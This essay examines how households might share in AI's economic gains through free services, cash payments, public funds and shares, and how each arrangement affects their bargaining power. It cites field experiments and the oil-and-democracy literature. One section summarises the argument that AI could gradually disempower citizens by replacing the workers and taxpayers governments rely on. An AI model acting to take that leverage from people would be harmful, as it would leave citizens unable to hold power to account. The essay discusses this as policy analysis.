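Free AI has already changed several times at short notice. In March 2025 OpenAI launched a popular image generator in ChatGPT but delayed it for free users because the company lacked computing power. That August it replaced GPT-4o, a model many users were attached to, with GPT-5. After complaints, it restored the old model within days, but only for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

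Limits on use can change just as quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI limited free users to six Sora videos a day, and Google cut the number of images free users could make with its newest model from three a day to two. Open models are safer from such changes because people can download and keep them, but their release can be delayed. OpenAI postponed its open model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, before releasing it in August.

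OpenAI then announced, on 16 January 2026, that it would show adverts to American users of free ChatGPT and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links the decision to the company's search for revenue before a possible stock market listing. Testing began on 9 February, and OpenAI (2026) later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It promised that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers.

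Not all of these changes made free users worse off. GPT-5 gave them a model that could reason through hard problems, and they had little access to such models before. Adverts may also make free access more secure, since a company that earns money from free users has a reason to keep them.

The first household in the example loses $5,000 worth of services if its provider halves the free allowance. But it may be able to replace them cheaply. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Go plan costs $8 a month and allows ten times as many messages as the free version. A household that switched to it would lose $96 a year, not $5,000. In general,

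**loss = the smaller of (value of the lost service, cost of replacing it)**

As long as companies compete, the cost of replacing a general chatbot should stay low. A family could lose much more if all the companies cut their free versions at once, or if it relied on a service that no other company offered, such as one for managing an illness.

Governments can also withdraw support, and people may find that support harder to replace. Alaska halved its dividend in 2016, and Mongolia stopped its universal cash payments after two years. If a government halved the second household's payment, the household would lose $5,000, which an $8 subscription could not replace. Cuts to public payments are rarer than changes to free AI services, but they can leave people who depend on the money unable to pay their rent, whereas the changes to free AI have so far mostly cost users little.

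### Shares as a hedge against AI

Each shock so far has come alone, but AI could change wages and profits together. If companies replace workers with AI and keep the savings, wages fall and profits rise. Shares then act as a hedge, gaining value as wages fall.

Suppose that wages and profits each make up half of national income, AI halves everyone's pay, and total output stays the same. Owners of capital get what workers lose, so profits rise by half. The fourth household loses $10,000 in pay but gains $5,000 in dividends. This compares with two other possibilities as follows:

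| What happens | Free services | Fixed cash | Fund dividend | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers: pay halves, profits rise by half | $10,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $25,000 |
| AI disappoints: pay holds, profits halve | $20,000 | $30,000 | $29,000 | $25,000 |
| AI investment crash: pay and profits both halve | $10,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $15,000 |

In the first two cases, the fourth household has $25,000 whether AI succeeds or fails, while the second household is $10,000 poorer if AI succeeds than if it fails. The fund's averaging weakens the hedge because the dividend takes five years to catch up with higher profits. If AI also raised output by a quarter, profits would double and the fourth household would have $30,000, as much as it had before.

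How much capital a household needs for a complete hedge depends on the labour share. If AI removes a fraction a of all wages, output doesn't change and L is the labour share, then

**change in household income = −a × W + a × K × L / (1 − L)**

W is the household's pay and K its income from capital. The two effects cancel when K / W = (1 − L) / L. With a labour share of 50%, a household needs as much income from capital as from work. The fourth household has only half as much, so its shares make up for half of the lost pay. It would need $500,000 of shares to be fully hedged. The poorer half of American households own so few stocks that most of them have almost no hedge.

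The formula also assumes that everyone loses the same fraction of their pay, but AI may first replace people in a few occupations, such as translators. If 1% of workers lose their jobs and companies keep all of those workers' wages, profits rise by 1%. The fourth household's dividends then go up by $100, which does very little for a translator who has lost $20,000. Unemployment insurance handles this case much better, because it pays only the people who have lost their jobs. Shares become a useful hedge only when job losses are so widespread that unemployment insurance would be hard to fund.

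If competition forces companies to pass the savings on as lower prices, wages can fall without profits rising, and the household gains as a customer rather than as a shareholder. The hedge also fails if the profits go to companies whose shares the household doesn't own.

### When jobs and dividends fall together

The scenario in the last row of the table is the most dangerous for shareholders. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres because they expect large profits. If investors lost confidence, construction would stop and builders, electricians and engineers would lose work. Households that had lost money on their shares would also spend less, so shops and restaurants would cut staff.

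Share prices and employment have fallen together before. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value, and American unemployment rose from about 4% to over 6% by mid-2003. In the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. Someone counting on shares to replace lost wages would have found that the shares had lost value too.

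A crash in AI share prices would not necessarily bring back the jobs already lost to AI, because companies could keep using the models they already had. Share prices can also collapse when the technology works well but competition leaves little profit for the firms that supply it. Wages could therefore stay low even after AI shares had lost most of their value.

In the crash, the fourth household gets only $15,000 from pay and dividends. Its necessities cost $18,000, so its exposure is $3,000. It can cover the gap by selling shares, but at half the old price. To keep spending $30,000 a year, it has to sell 12% of its stake in the first year, compared with 4% if its pay halves but share prices don't fall. The stake then lasts about seven years instead of more than 17, assuming neither pay nor share prices recover.

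The first household has only $10,000 to spend, and it may also lose some of its services. If investors stopped covering AI companies' losses, the companies might cut free allowances just as more people needed help with job applications and benefit claims.

The second household does best, with $20,000, if the state keeps paying and prices don't jump. A government with good credit can borrow to keep paying through a slump, but one that prints too much money may repeat Iran's experience. If the household instead received half of its $10,000 as a price-indexed payment and half as dividends, it would have $17,500 in the crash and $22,500 if AI replaced workers and profits rose by half. This mix pays less than fixed cash in the crash and less than shares if AI succeeds, but the household wouldn't have to predict which would happen.

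## Bargaining power with employers and AI companies

A regular payment or dividend helps a household after a job ends. It can also help before then, because someone who can manage for a few months without wages can turn down a bad offer. Households also need to be able to turn down bad offers from AI companies once they rely on them for advice, schooling or paperwork.

### Refusing a job

Suppose a warehouse offers a woman $15 an hour, and she could probably find $18 an hour if she searched for another two months. Waiting would cost her about $5,200 in wages, but the better job would pay about $6,200 more a year, so she would make up the lost wages after ten months. If her rent is due next week and she has no savings, she has to accept the $15, but an income of $1,000 a month would let her wait.

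An income gives a worker bargaining power only if it continues when she refuses a job. A basic income or a dividend would continue, but unemployment benefit often stops, because many countries don't pay it to people who turn down suitable work.

A free AI service gives a worker the freedom to leave her employer only if it helps her earn money on her own. Take a bookkeeper who earns $40,000 at an accounting firm and could earn $25,000 on her own. If AI lets her handle more clients and earn $38,000 on her own, the firm has to treat her better or risk losing her. But her clients have the same AI and may start doing their own books, and other bookkeepers can also take on more clients. Her fees could fall until she would again earn only $25,000 on her own.

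### India's employment guarantee

The best evidence that a better fallback raises wages comes from India, which from 2006 guaranteed each rural household up to 100 days of paid public work a year. Wages often arrived late, and officials stole some of the money. The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to fix this with biometric cards that workers used to collect their pay. It introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts of about 62,500 people each, so Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, could measure the reform's effect on the whole local economy. A comparison of single villages could have missed much of the effect, because farm labourers travel to nearby villages for work.

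The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. Only about a seventh of the extra earnings came from the scheme's public work. Most of the rest came from private employers, who paid higher wages and hired more people.

Employers usually hire fewer people when wages go up, but they may hire more if they had been keeping wages low, a situation economists call monopsony. Suppose each worker on a farm produces 300 rupees' worth of crops a day, and the landowner employs ten people at 200 rupees each. An eleventh would come only for 210. Paying everyone 210 would add a total of 100 rupees to the other ten workers' wages, so the eleventh would cost 310 rupees and the landowner doesn't hire her. If public work then pays 250 rupees, the landowner has to pay everyone 250 anyway. The eleventh worker now costs 250, less than the value of what she produces,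 so the landowner hires her.

Several findings fit this explanation. The lowest wage workers said they would accept rose, and landowners earned less from their land. Employment grew most in villages where a few people owned much of the land. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that market power explains the pattern better than higher productivity does. Bargaining may not account for all the gain, though. Businesses outside farming also grew quickly, probably in part because people had more money to spend locally.

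Employers elsewhere have some of this power too. Economists measure it by how many more workers a firm attracts when it raises pay. If a 1% raise increases its workforce by ε%, then in the standard model

**wage / value of what the worker produces = ε / (1 + ε)**

*Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) draws together earlier reviews of the evidence and shows that the answer depends heavily on the method. Studies that estimate ε directly have a median of 1.4, which means workers get 58% of what they produce. Studies that work backwards from employment to wages have a median of about 14, which means workers get 93%. The review also finds strong signs that researchers using the direct method have published their results selectively. It concludes that firms can hold wages about 12% below what workers produce, and further below for nurses and teachers, who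 often have few employers to choose from.

A worker who produces $50,000 a year and is paid 12% less than that gets $44,000. A better fallback could therefore raise her pay by up to $6,000. If she demanded more, the firm would do better without her.

### A guarantee that stops at harvest time

Indian landowners understood that the job guarantee could raise wages. They vehemently opposed its introduction, according to Ideas for India, a website on Indian economic policy. A new law replaced the guarantee on 1 July 2026. *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, in The News Minute, explains that the law raises the limit from 100 to 125 days of work a year but stops the work for 60 days during peak sowing and harvesting. The government's Press Information Bureau says the pause is meant to make enough labour available to farms. The government had already formed a panel of chief ministers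 in 2018 to address rising farm costs, according to Scroll, an Indian news site. This reflected the view that the guarantee had let farm workers demand higher wages in those seasons. But the pause contrasts sharply with what the panel recommended in 2020.

Having other work to turn to gives a labourer the most bargaining power at harvest, when crops will spoil if nobody picks them. The new law therefore offers her more income over the year but less bargaining power in those weeks. The higher limit on days of work may not raise her income much, though, since the average household in the scheme has recently got only about 50 days a year.

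Workers also need to trust that the public job exists, because a landowner has little reason to match an offer that they can't take up. The national government used to pay all the wages, but most state governments must now pay 40% of the cost, and at least three states have objected. *Jobs vanish in villages as MGNREGS fades, VB-G RAM G faces delays* (Mohanty, 2026) reported in April that payments under the old scheme had been frozen since January and that work was coming to a halt.

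### Why the American trial didn't raise wages

People who received $1,000 a month in a trial in Texas and Illinois were more likely than the control group to be looking for a job, but more selective about which one they took, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Vivalt and colleagues found that the longer searches didn't lead to better jobs. The recipients with the highest incomes and their partners reduced their combined work the most, by 3.7 hours a week. The reduction was 2.1 hours among the poorest, although that estimate is less precise.

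One likely reason is that the recipients were spread over large areas. An employer in Dallas that interviewed one of them had no reason to raise its offer, because many other applicants had no such income. In India, and in the Kenyan villages where every adult received cash, the whole workforce had better alternatives, and wages rose.

Cash is also a weaker bargaining tool than a guaranteed job, because people receive it whether or not they accept the employer's offer. In the bargaining model with a logarithm, an unconditional income of $50 raises the wage of a worker with a $10 fallback from about $41 to about $50. If she gets the extra $50 only by refusing the offer, for instance by taking a public job that pays $60 in total, the wage rises to about $79.

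The public job also costs the state little if most people use it only as a threat when bargaining with employers. But the worker with the unconditional income ends up with $100, counting her wage and the payment, compared with $79 for the worker with the public job offer. The unconditional income also supports people who can't work.

### When a machine can do the job for less

A worker's refusal matters only if the employer would lose something by it. Go back to the simpler version of the model, in which the two sides split the gain equally, and suppose the worker's fallback is $30. Without machines, her wage is $65. If a machine can do the same work for $50, the employer can make $50 without her. That leaves $100 − $30 − $50 = $20 to split, and her wage falls to $40. In general,

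**wage = ½ × (worker's fallback + cost of the machine)**

as long as the machine costs more than her fallback. If it costs less, no wage suits both sides.

| Cost of the machine | Wage if the fallback is $10 | Wage if the fallback is $30 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | $55 | $65 |
| $80 | $45 | $55 |
| $50 | $30 | $40 |
| $30 | $20 | $30, no better than refusing |
| $20 | $15 | No job |

A larger fallback still adds $10 to the wage in the first four rows, but it doesn't stop the wage from falling as the machine gets cheaper. In the last row, the worker with the larger fallback has no job, but her $30 fallback is twice what the other worker earns. She needs it to live on, and it no longer helps her negotiate.

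This could happen quickly for work done on a screen. If the price of the necessary AI fell 13-fold in a year, a machine that cost $50 would then cost less than $4. Robots will probably get cheaper much more slowly, so nurses and plumbers may keep their bargaining power longer than translators.

Some workers could even gain bargaining power. If a technician looks after 20 robots that stop working without her, her employer would lose the output of all 20 if she left, so she can demand a high wage until the firm trains a second technician or automates her work too. The 19 people whom the robots replaced have no such bargaining power, and a basic income wouldn't give them any.

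### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a company's service gets worse. They can leave for a competitor, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes customers slower to leave, which gives their complaints a chance to work.

Exit and voice can reinforce each other. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in 2025, complaints led it to restore the model within days for paying customers, who could have cancelled their subscriptions. But easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries when its service was poor. The railway could rely on public money, so losing them didn't force it to improve, and the people most likely to complain had gone.

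Free users of AI have a similar problem. If a company spends $3 a month on a user and earns nothing from her, it saves money when she leaves. It may still want to keep her because she might subscribe later, or because investors care about the number of users. She has more bargaining power if the company shows her ads, because it loses that revenue when she leaves.

### What makes leaving easier

Many people already use more than one AI service. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users used an average of 2.6 products, and one in ten used at least five. About 81% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 19% Claude. People who used several products didn't value AI significantly more than those who used one. The researchers suggest this may be because the products are close substitutes for the average user.

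This limits what any one company can charge. The $124.50 a month that the average user wanted was for giving up every AI tool at once. Losing one of them costs much less, and

**the most a company can charge above its rival = extra value of its service + cost of switching**

Suppose a man values his usual assistant at $50 a month and a free rival at $46. Moving his files and preferences would take three hours, which he values at $60, or $5 a month over a year. The company that runs his usual assistant can charge him up to $9 a month before he switches. If he could move everything in a few minutes, it could charge only about $4. Without a rival, it could charge $50.

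Models that anyone can download add to the competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable model. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap was once far wider. According to SemiAnalysis, which analyses the AI industry, Meta's downloadable Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a set of tests where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

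Few households could run the best of these models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card holds 32, so a family would need about 47 cards, costing over $100,000. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that one such card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use. At $8 a month, a subscription would take 26 years to add up to $2,500.

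Most people therefore benefit from downloadable models indirectly, because other companies can run them and compete on price. Moonshot itself charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that rate, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens cost $5, not counting the questions and any reasoning the model does first. A company that charged $50 for 1,000 similar answers would soon face cheaper offers.

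A three-month gap hardly matters to a family that wants a tutor, but it could matter in a dispute where a tenant's AI has to find the weak point in a letter that the landlord's better AI wrote. Developers could also stop releasing their models. People would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each month.

### What makes leaving harder

When the models are this similar, companies need another way to keep their customers. Epoch AI expects them to keep building better models or to compete on other things, such as how well their AI works with customers' other software. This integration is useful, but it also makes it harder for customers to switch to another company.

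Personal history also makes it harder to switch assistants. An assistant that has two years of notes on a child's schoolwork or a parent's illness gives better answers than a new one. European law lets people transfer the data they have provided to a company, but this right generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred from it. A family could therefore export every conversation and still lose the summary that made the assistant useful.

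Companies trying to win customers have a reason to help them switch. In October 2025 Anthropic let paying users of Claude import what ChatGPT or Gemini remembered about them. The market leader has less to gain from making such transfers easy, so a legal right to them may still be necessary. The history of mobile phones suggests that such a right can lower prices. After American customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed company in 2003, the economist Minjung Park found, prices fell by about 7% for plans with the most minutes but by only 1% for those with the fewest. A similar rule for AI might also help heavy users most.

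Bundling makes it harder to refuse an AI product. An assistant built into a phone may be able to read messages and change appointments when a rival's app can't. At work, the employer usually chooses the software. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions for Word and Excel and raised the price. In Australia, the yearly personal plan went up by 45%. Subscribers could keep the old plan without Copilot, but Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden this option from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

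People who exchange their attention or data for a service can find it hard to notice when the company takes more of either, because they don't get a bill when an app shows more adverts or keeps their conversations for longer. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude's individual users, including those on paid plans, whether it could train its models on their chats. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for five years instead of 30 days.

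Three-quarters of the users in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't pay, and they have few legal claims if a service gets worse. The terms of use they accept usually allow the company to change or end the service. OpenAI's standard terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. European consumer law gives some protection to people who provide personal data instead of money. They can demand a repair or end the contract if a digital service is faulty, but they can't get a price reduction because they paid nothing.

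Free offers can also end after people have come to depend on them. From 2015 Google Photos stored unlimited pictures for free at slightly reduced quality. In June 2021 new pictures began to count towards a limit of 15 gigabytes, beyond which users had to pay. Google exempted pictures already uploaded, but anyone who wanted to leave had to move years of photographs. AI companies that give away a year's subscription could likewise start charging once users find it hard to switch.

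### When competition is enough

Competition protects AI users well if several companies want their business and users can take their history with them when they switch. A household can then get a fair price without owning shares in an AI company or having a seat on its board, because it can leave or because enough other customers would.

But companies compete for customers who bring in money. A family that has lost its wages is less likely to subscribe and less valuable to advertisers, so it may get worse offers just when it needs more help. Competition also fails to protect users when every company faces the same pressure. If chips become scarce, all of them may cut their free versions at the same time. Hirschman pointed out that unhappy customers can move between equally bad companies, with each company replacing the customers it loses with those its rivals lose. A job applicant rejected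 by an employer's AI also can't switch to a different one.

Owning shares would do little about most of these problems. Suppose everyone in the country has one free AI account, and every AI company starts charging $10 a month per account. Each person then pays $120 a year. If a public fund owns 5% of the companies and passes on its part of the extra revenue, each person gets back $6. With a 50% stake, they get back $60, while a rival that still charged nothing would save them the whole $120.

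## Bargaining power over governments and owners

A customer who dislikes one AI company can try another, but if a government stops paying a basic income, no rival will pay it instead. Every form of support depends on someone who could end it, so a household's security depends partly on who that is and on what citizens could do to stop them.

### Who controls the machines

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing the gains, from least to most, by how much control citizens have over the capital that earns the income. Philanthropy, in which rich owners give money away voluntarily, ranks lowest. Under a basic income, citizens control capital only by electing the people who tax and regulate companies. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, even in a company that has moved abroad. Personal stakes let citizens vote the shares themselves. In the highest-ranked arrangement, each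 citizen would own particular machines and have a device to redirect, switch off or destroy them.

"Kill switches" that let people turn off the machines they control would replace the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the switches may sound cartoonish, and use them mainly to show what full control would mean. Suppose machines produce everything in a country, and each adult controls an equal part of them. If the government cancelled people's dividends and 30% of adults responded by switching off their machines for a month, the country would lose 2.5% of its yearly output. But the switches could also cut the power to a hospital, and a hacker who got hold of them could threaten the whole country. A government that feared a machine strike could also confiscate the switches first.

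The ranking leaves out free services. A company's free chatbot would rank just above philanthropy. Users have no vote in the company and usually no legal claim to the service, but the company may have a commercial reason to keep providing it, which a donor lacks. Services that the state guarantees would rank next to basic income, because voters control both in the same way. A downloaded AI model is hard to rank, because the family that runs it controls it almost completely, but it doesn't provide money for expenses such as rent.

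| Arrangement | Who could end it | What citizens could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Ask them to continue |
| A company's free services | The company | Complain or switch to a rival |
| Basic income or state services | The legislature | Vote, protest, or sue if the law gives them a right |
| Public fund | The legislature | The same, and press the fund to use its votes |
| Personal stakes | A government that taxes or takes the shares | Vote, sue, or sell if the rules allow it |
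| Stakes with off switches | Anyone who can seize or disable the switches | Stop the machines |

Giving each citizen control of a personal stake can leave citizens with less control as a group. If 270 million adults hold equal stakes that add up to 30% of a company, no single adult's vote matters, and few will study the company's plans before voting. A public fund with the same 30% could vote as a bloc. Trammell and Ho therefore think that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than scattered personal stakes would. People who own shares through an index fund often cannot vote directly, because the fund's manager usually votes the shares.

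### Why governments might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over governments without a coup or a sudden takeover by AI. The part of their argument that concerns the state goes roughly like this:

1. Governments need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and carry out official decisions.
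2. This need gives even selfish rulers a reason to look after people. A country that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and a ruler who mistreats the families of soldiers may lose the army.
3. AI could do most of the work, generate most of the taxable profits and run much of the army, police and administration.
4. Strikes, tax refusal and disobedience would then do a government little harm.
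5. Public support would continue only as long as the people in charge wanted it to.

To see how the fourth step follows from the third, suppose a government collects $80 in taxes from workers and $20 from AI companies. A strike that halves wages costs it $40. If the government instead collects $5 from workers and $95 from AI companies, the same strike costs it $2.50.

For the second step, Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work by Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects helped make states more responsive. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education to develop their economies, and democracy followed about two generations later.

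People would still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI to write laws and officials rely on it to apply them. A government with enough surveillance could also stop protests before they grow. A country that spends heavily on its people may fall behind a rival that spends the money on AI and weapons. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use some of those profits to influence politics.

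In the milder outcome they describe, people stay well off, perhaps through a basic income or shares, but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

The argument holds only if AI keeps improving until it can replace nearly everyone a government relies on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while countries still needed human soldiers, nurses and electricians, those people would keep their bargaining power and could use it to defend others.

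Sharing may also require less goodwill in a richer economy. If output grew tenfold, paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take 1% of GDP instead of 10%, so even fairly indifferent owners might tolerate it. They would have less reason to let the payments grow with the economy.

### What pensioners show

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose work employers don't value highly. Governments would probably spend less on pensions if they supported only the people they needed.

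Pensioners have political advantages that people without work might lack. They vote in large numbers. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those under 25. Workers also expect to grow old, so a 40-year-old who votes to cut pensions is cutting her own future income, and may have to pay her parents' bills. A similar interest protects disabled people, since anyone can have an accident.

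In the United States, benefits that most voters don't expect to need have kept their value less well than pensions. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, while the main federal grant for cash aid to poor families has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996 and has lost about half its value to inflation. Neither group of recipients has much power to strike, so strike power can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that most voters expect to draw a pension but don't expect to need cash aid.

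People who lose their jobs to AI could still have influence as voters. If AI replaced most workers, most voters would depend on public support or expect to. They would outnumber today's pensioners and have a strong incentive to vote for generous payments.

However, today's pensioners live in countries that still run on human work. If a government ignored an election and stopped paying pensions, it would face strikes, and its soldiers and police might refuse to protect it. People in a fully automated country could still vote, but they might have no such way to make a government respect the result. No country has yet tested whether votes alone are enough.

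Trammell and Ho suggest a way payments could continue even so. If one rich person cheats on her taxes today, other rich people in effect help punish her, because their taxes pay for the courts. They keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. This works well against a single cheat, but it may fail if most owners agree to stop paying together. Trammell and Ho note that the same logic could sustain voluntary philanthropy forever, and that nobody proposes relying on that.

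### Water tanks and political favours in Brazil

Support can also give politicians power over the people who receive it. In the dry north-east of Brazil, poor families often ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment. Politicians grant about half of these requests and often favour people who support them in return, an exchange called clientelism. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would ask for fewer favours if they were less exposed to drought.

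Researchers worked with a Brazilian organisation that builds concrete cisterns beside houses. A cistern costs about $1,000 and stores up to 16,000 litres of rain from the roof. They randomly assigned 615 households in 189 neighbourhoods to receive one from January 2012, and compared them with 693 households in 236 other neighbourhoods. Local politicians had no say in who got a cistern.

People in the cistern group were 3 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for a private benefit, a fall of 17%. Requests for things other than water also fell, and requests were still lower in the year after the election. The whole effect came from people who were probably already exchanging support for favours. Their requests fell by 10.9 percentage points, or 38%.

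The cisterns also seem to have changed how people voted. Brazil assigns each voter to a voting machine, so the researchers could compare machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of people from the cistern group. They estimate that being in the cistern group made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. Sitting politicians have more favours to hand out than challengers, so voters who need fewer favours have less reason to keep them in office.

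Because the government unexpectedly paid for more cisterns, 65% of the comparison households also had one by late 2013. Having a cistern therefore probably had a larger effect than these figures suggest. Other researchers reran the analysis and reproduced the results, according to the team's *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*.

A cistern keeps working whoever wins the election, while a politician's favours may stop. But cisterns didn't make families fully independent. In the driest places, the average household in the cistern group took about 4,000 litres from water trucks in 2012, and still depended on someone to send them. Similarly, a personal stake in AI companies could free a voter from relying on the mayor's favours but leave her dependent on the companies and on the courts that enforce her rights.

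### Taxpayers in Congo

People who pay taxes can withhold them from the government. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) studied what happened when a Congolese provincial government first tried to collect property tax from most residents of the city of Kananga. In 2016 it sent collectors door to door in a random subset of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. In the rest, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did.

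The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so it required more commitment than answering a survey. Weigel measured participation an average of about eight months after the collectors came and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

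People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people the collectors had only registered. Weigel thinks the best explanation is that people were bargaining, demanding better services before they would pay. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But bargaining can't explain why people who had already paid also took part. The campaign also convinced residents that the government had more money and wasted less of it, so meetings may have seemed more worthwhile.

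ICTD, a research centre for tax and development, cautions that most residents had never faced this tax and that the effect may wear off as they get used to it. People may also react less to taxes they don't notice. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (2020) that taxes hidden in prices, such as value-added tax, may create much less pressure on governments than direct taxes. If so, a consumption tax or token tax might fund a basic income well without making people feel much like taxpayers.

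### Taxes and windfalls in Indonesia

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment comparing taxes with windfalls, which are revenues a government gets without taxing local people, such as oil money or central grants. The participants were 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group paid a simulated district tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while the other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls.

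Members of the tax group were 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and 6 percentage points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district's leader that they were dissatisfied. But they weren't more likely to send a postcard, whatever its message, or to take part in politics in other ways.

Paler also told some people in both groups how the district spent its money. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. Among people who knew about the spending, the windfall group was no more tolerant of waste than the tax group. A country that lives on AI profits might therefore keep its citizens alert by publishing clear accounts. A reproduction using the original data confirmed seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*.

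Results from later experiments differ on how much the source of the money matters. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) found that people in Ghana and Uganda cared about oil, aid and tax revenue about equally, possibly because they felt that all of it was theirs. *Owning It*, a 2022 paper on the same two countries, concludes that a stronger feeling of ownership over public money makes people demand more from the government. This suggests that a public fund could have the same effect as a tax if citizens saw it as their own.

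But a sense of ownership may be hard to create. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, tried to strengthen it in Peruvian villages that receive mining fees, but succeeded only slightly, and only for money from local taxes. People who felt more ownership said they would watch the local government more closely, but they didn't do anything more demanding than that. Calling an AI fund "the people's money" may achieve even less if people never receive a payment from it.

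### Does oil weaken democracy?

Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest thing to a large-scale test of the pessimistic argument, because their governments need relatively little from taxpayers. According to the usual theory, rulers use oil money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for loyal security forces. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the evidence, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

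Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this view. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil countries with other countries. But Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differed in many ways before anyone found oil, and those differences might explain their politics. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources, and they kept this conclusion in the published version (2011).

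Andersen and Ross (2014, *The Big Oil Change*) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, so the oil did little for local rulers. Then governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at about the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo's study had combined many decades when governments got little oil money with about 30 years when they got a lot.

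Lall (2017) used a different method to deal with missing data and also found a negative effect of oil after the takeovers. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index from 0 to 100 had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common.

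Something else may have happened in these oil-producing countries around the same time, although the researchers consider that unlikely. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil. On balance, the evidence since about 1980 favours Ross's side, but mostly for authoritarian countries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Most AI profits now go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. If a government takes half of the companies' shares, more of the money will reach the public, but the government will also depend less on taxpayers. In a democracy with strong courts and a free press, that drawback may be small compared with the extra money. An authoritarian government could use the same fund to stay in power. This might be easier for it than for oil-rich rulers, who still need people to serve as soldiers and police.

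A government could reduce this risk by paying out all of the fund's income and then taxing some of it back. Suppose the fund earns $10,000 per person. If the government keeps $3,000 and pays out $7,000, people may never think about the $3,000. If it pays out $10,000 and sends everyone a tax bill for $3,000, they end up with the same amount but can see what the government costs. The experiments in Congo and Indonesia suggest that more people would ask what they were getting for the money. But refusing to pay would give them little leverage if the government could deduct unpaid tax from the next payment. If citizens held personal stakes instead, the dividends would go straight to them and the government would have to collect the tax from them.

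### Rights, favours and the next budget

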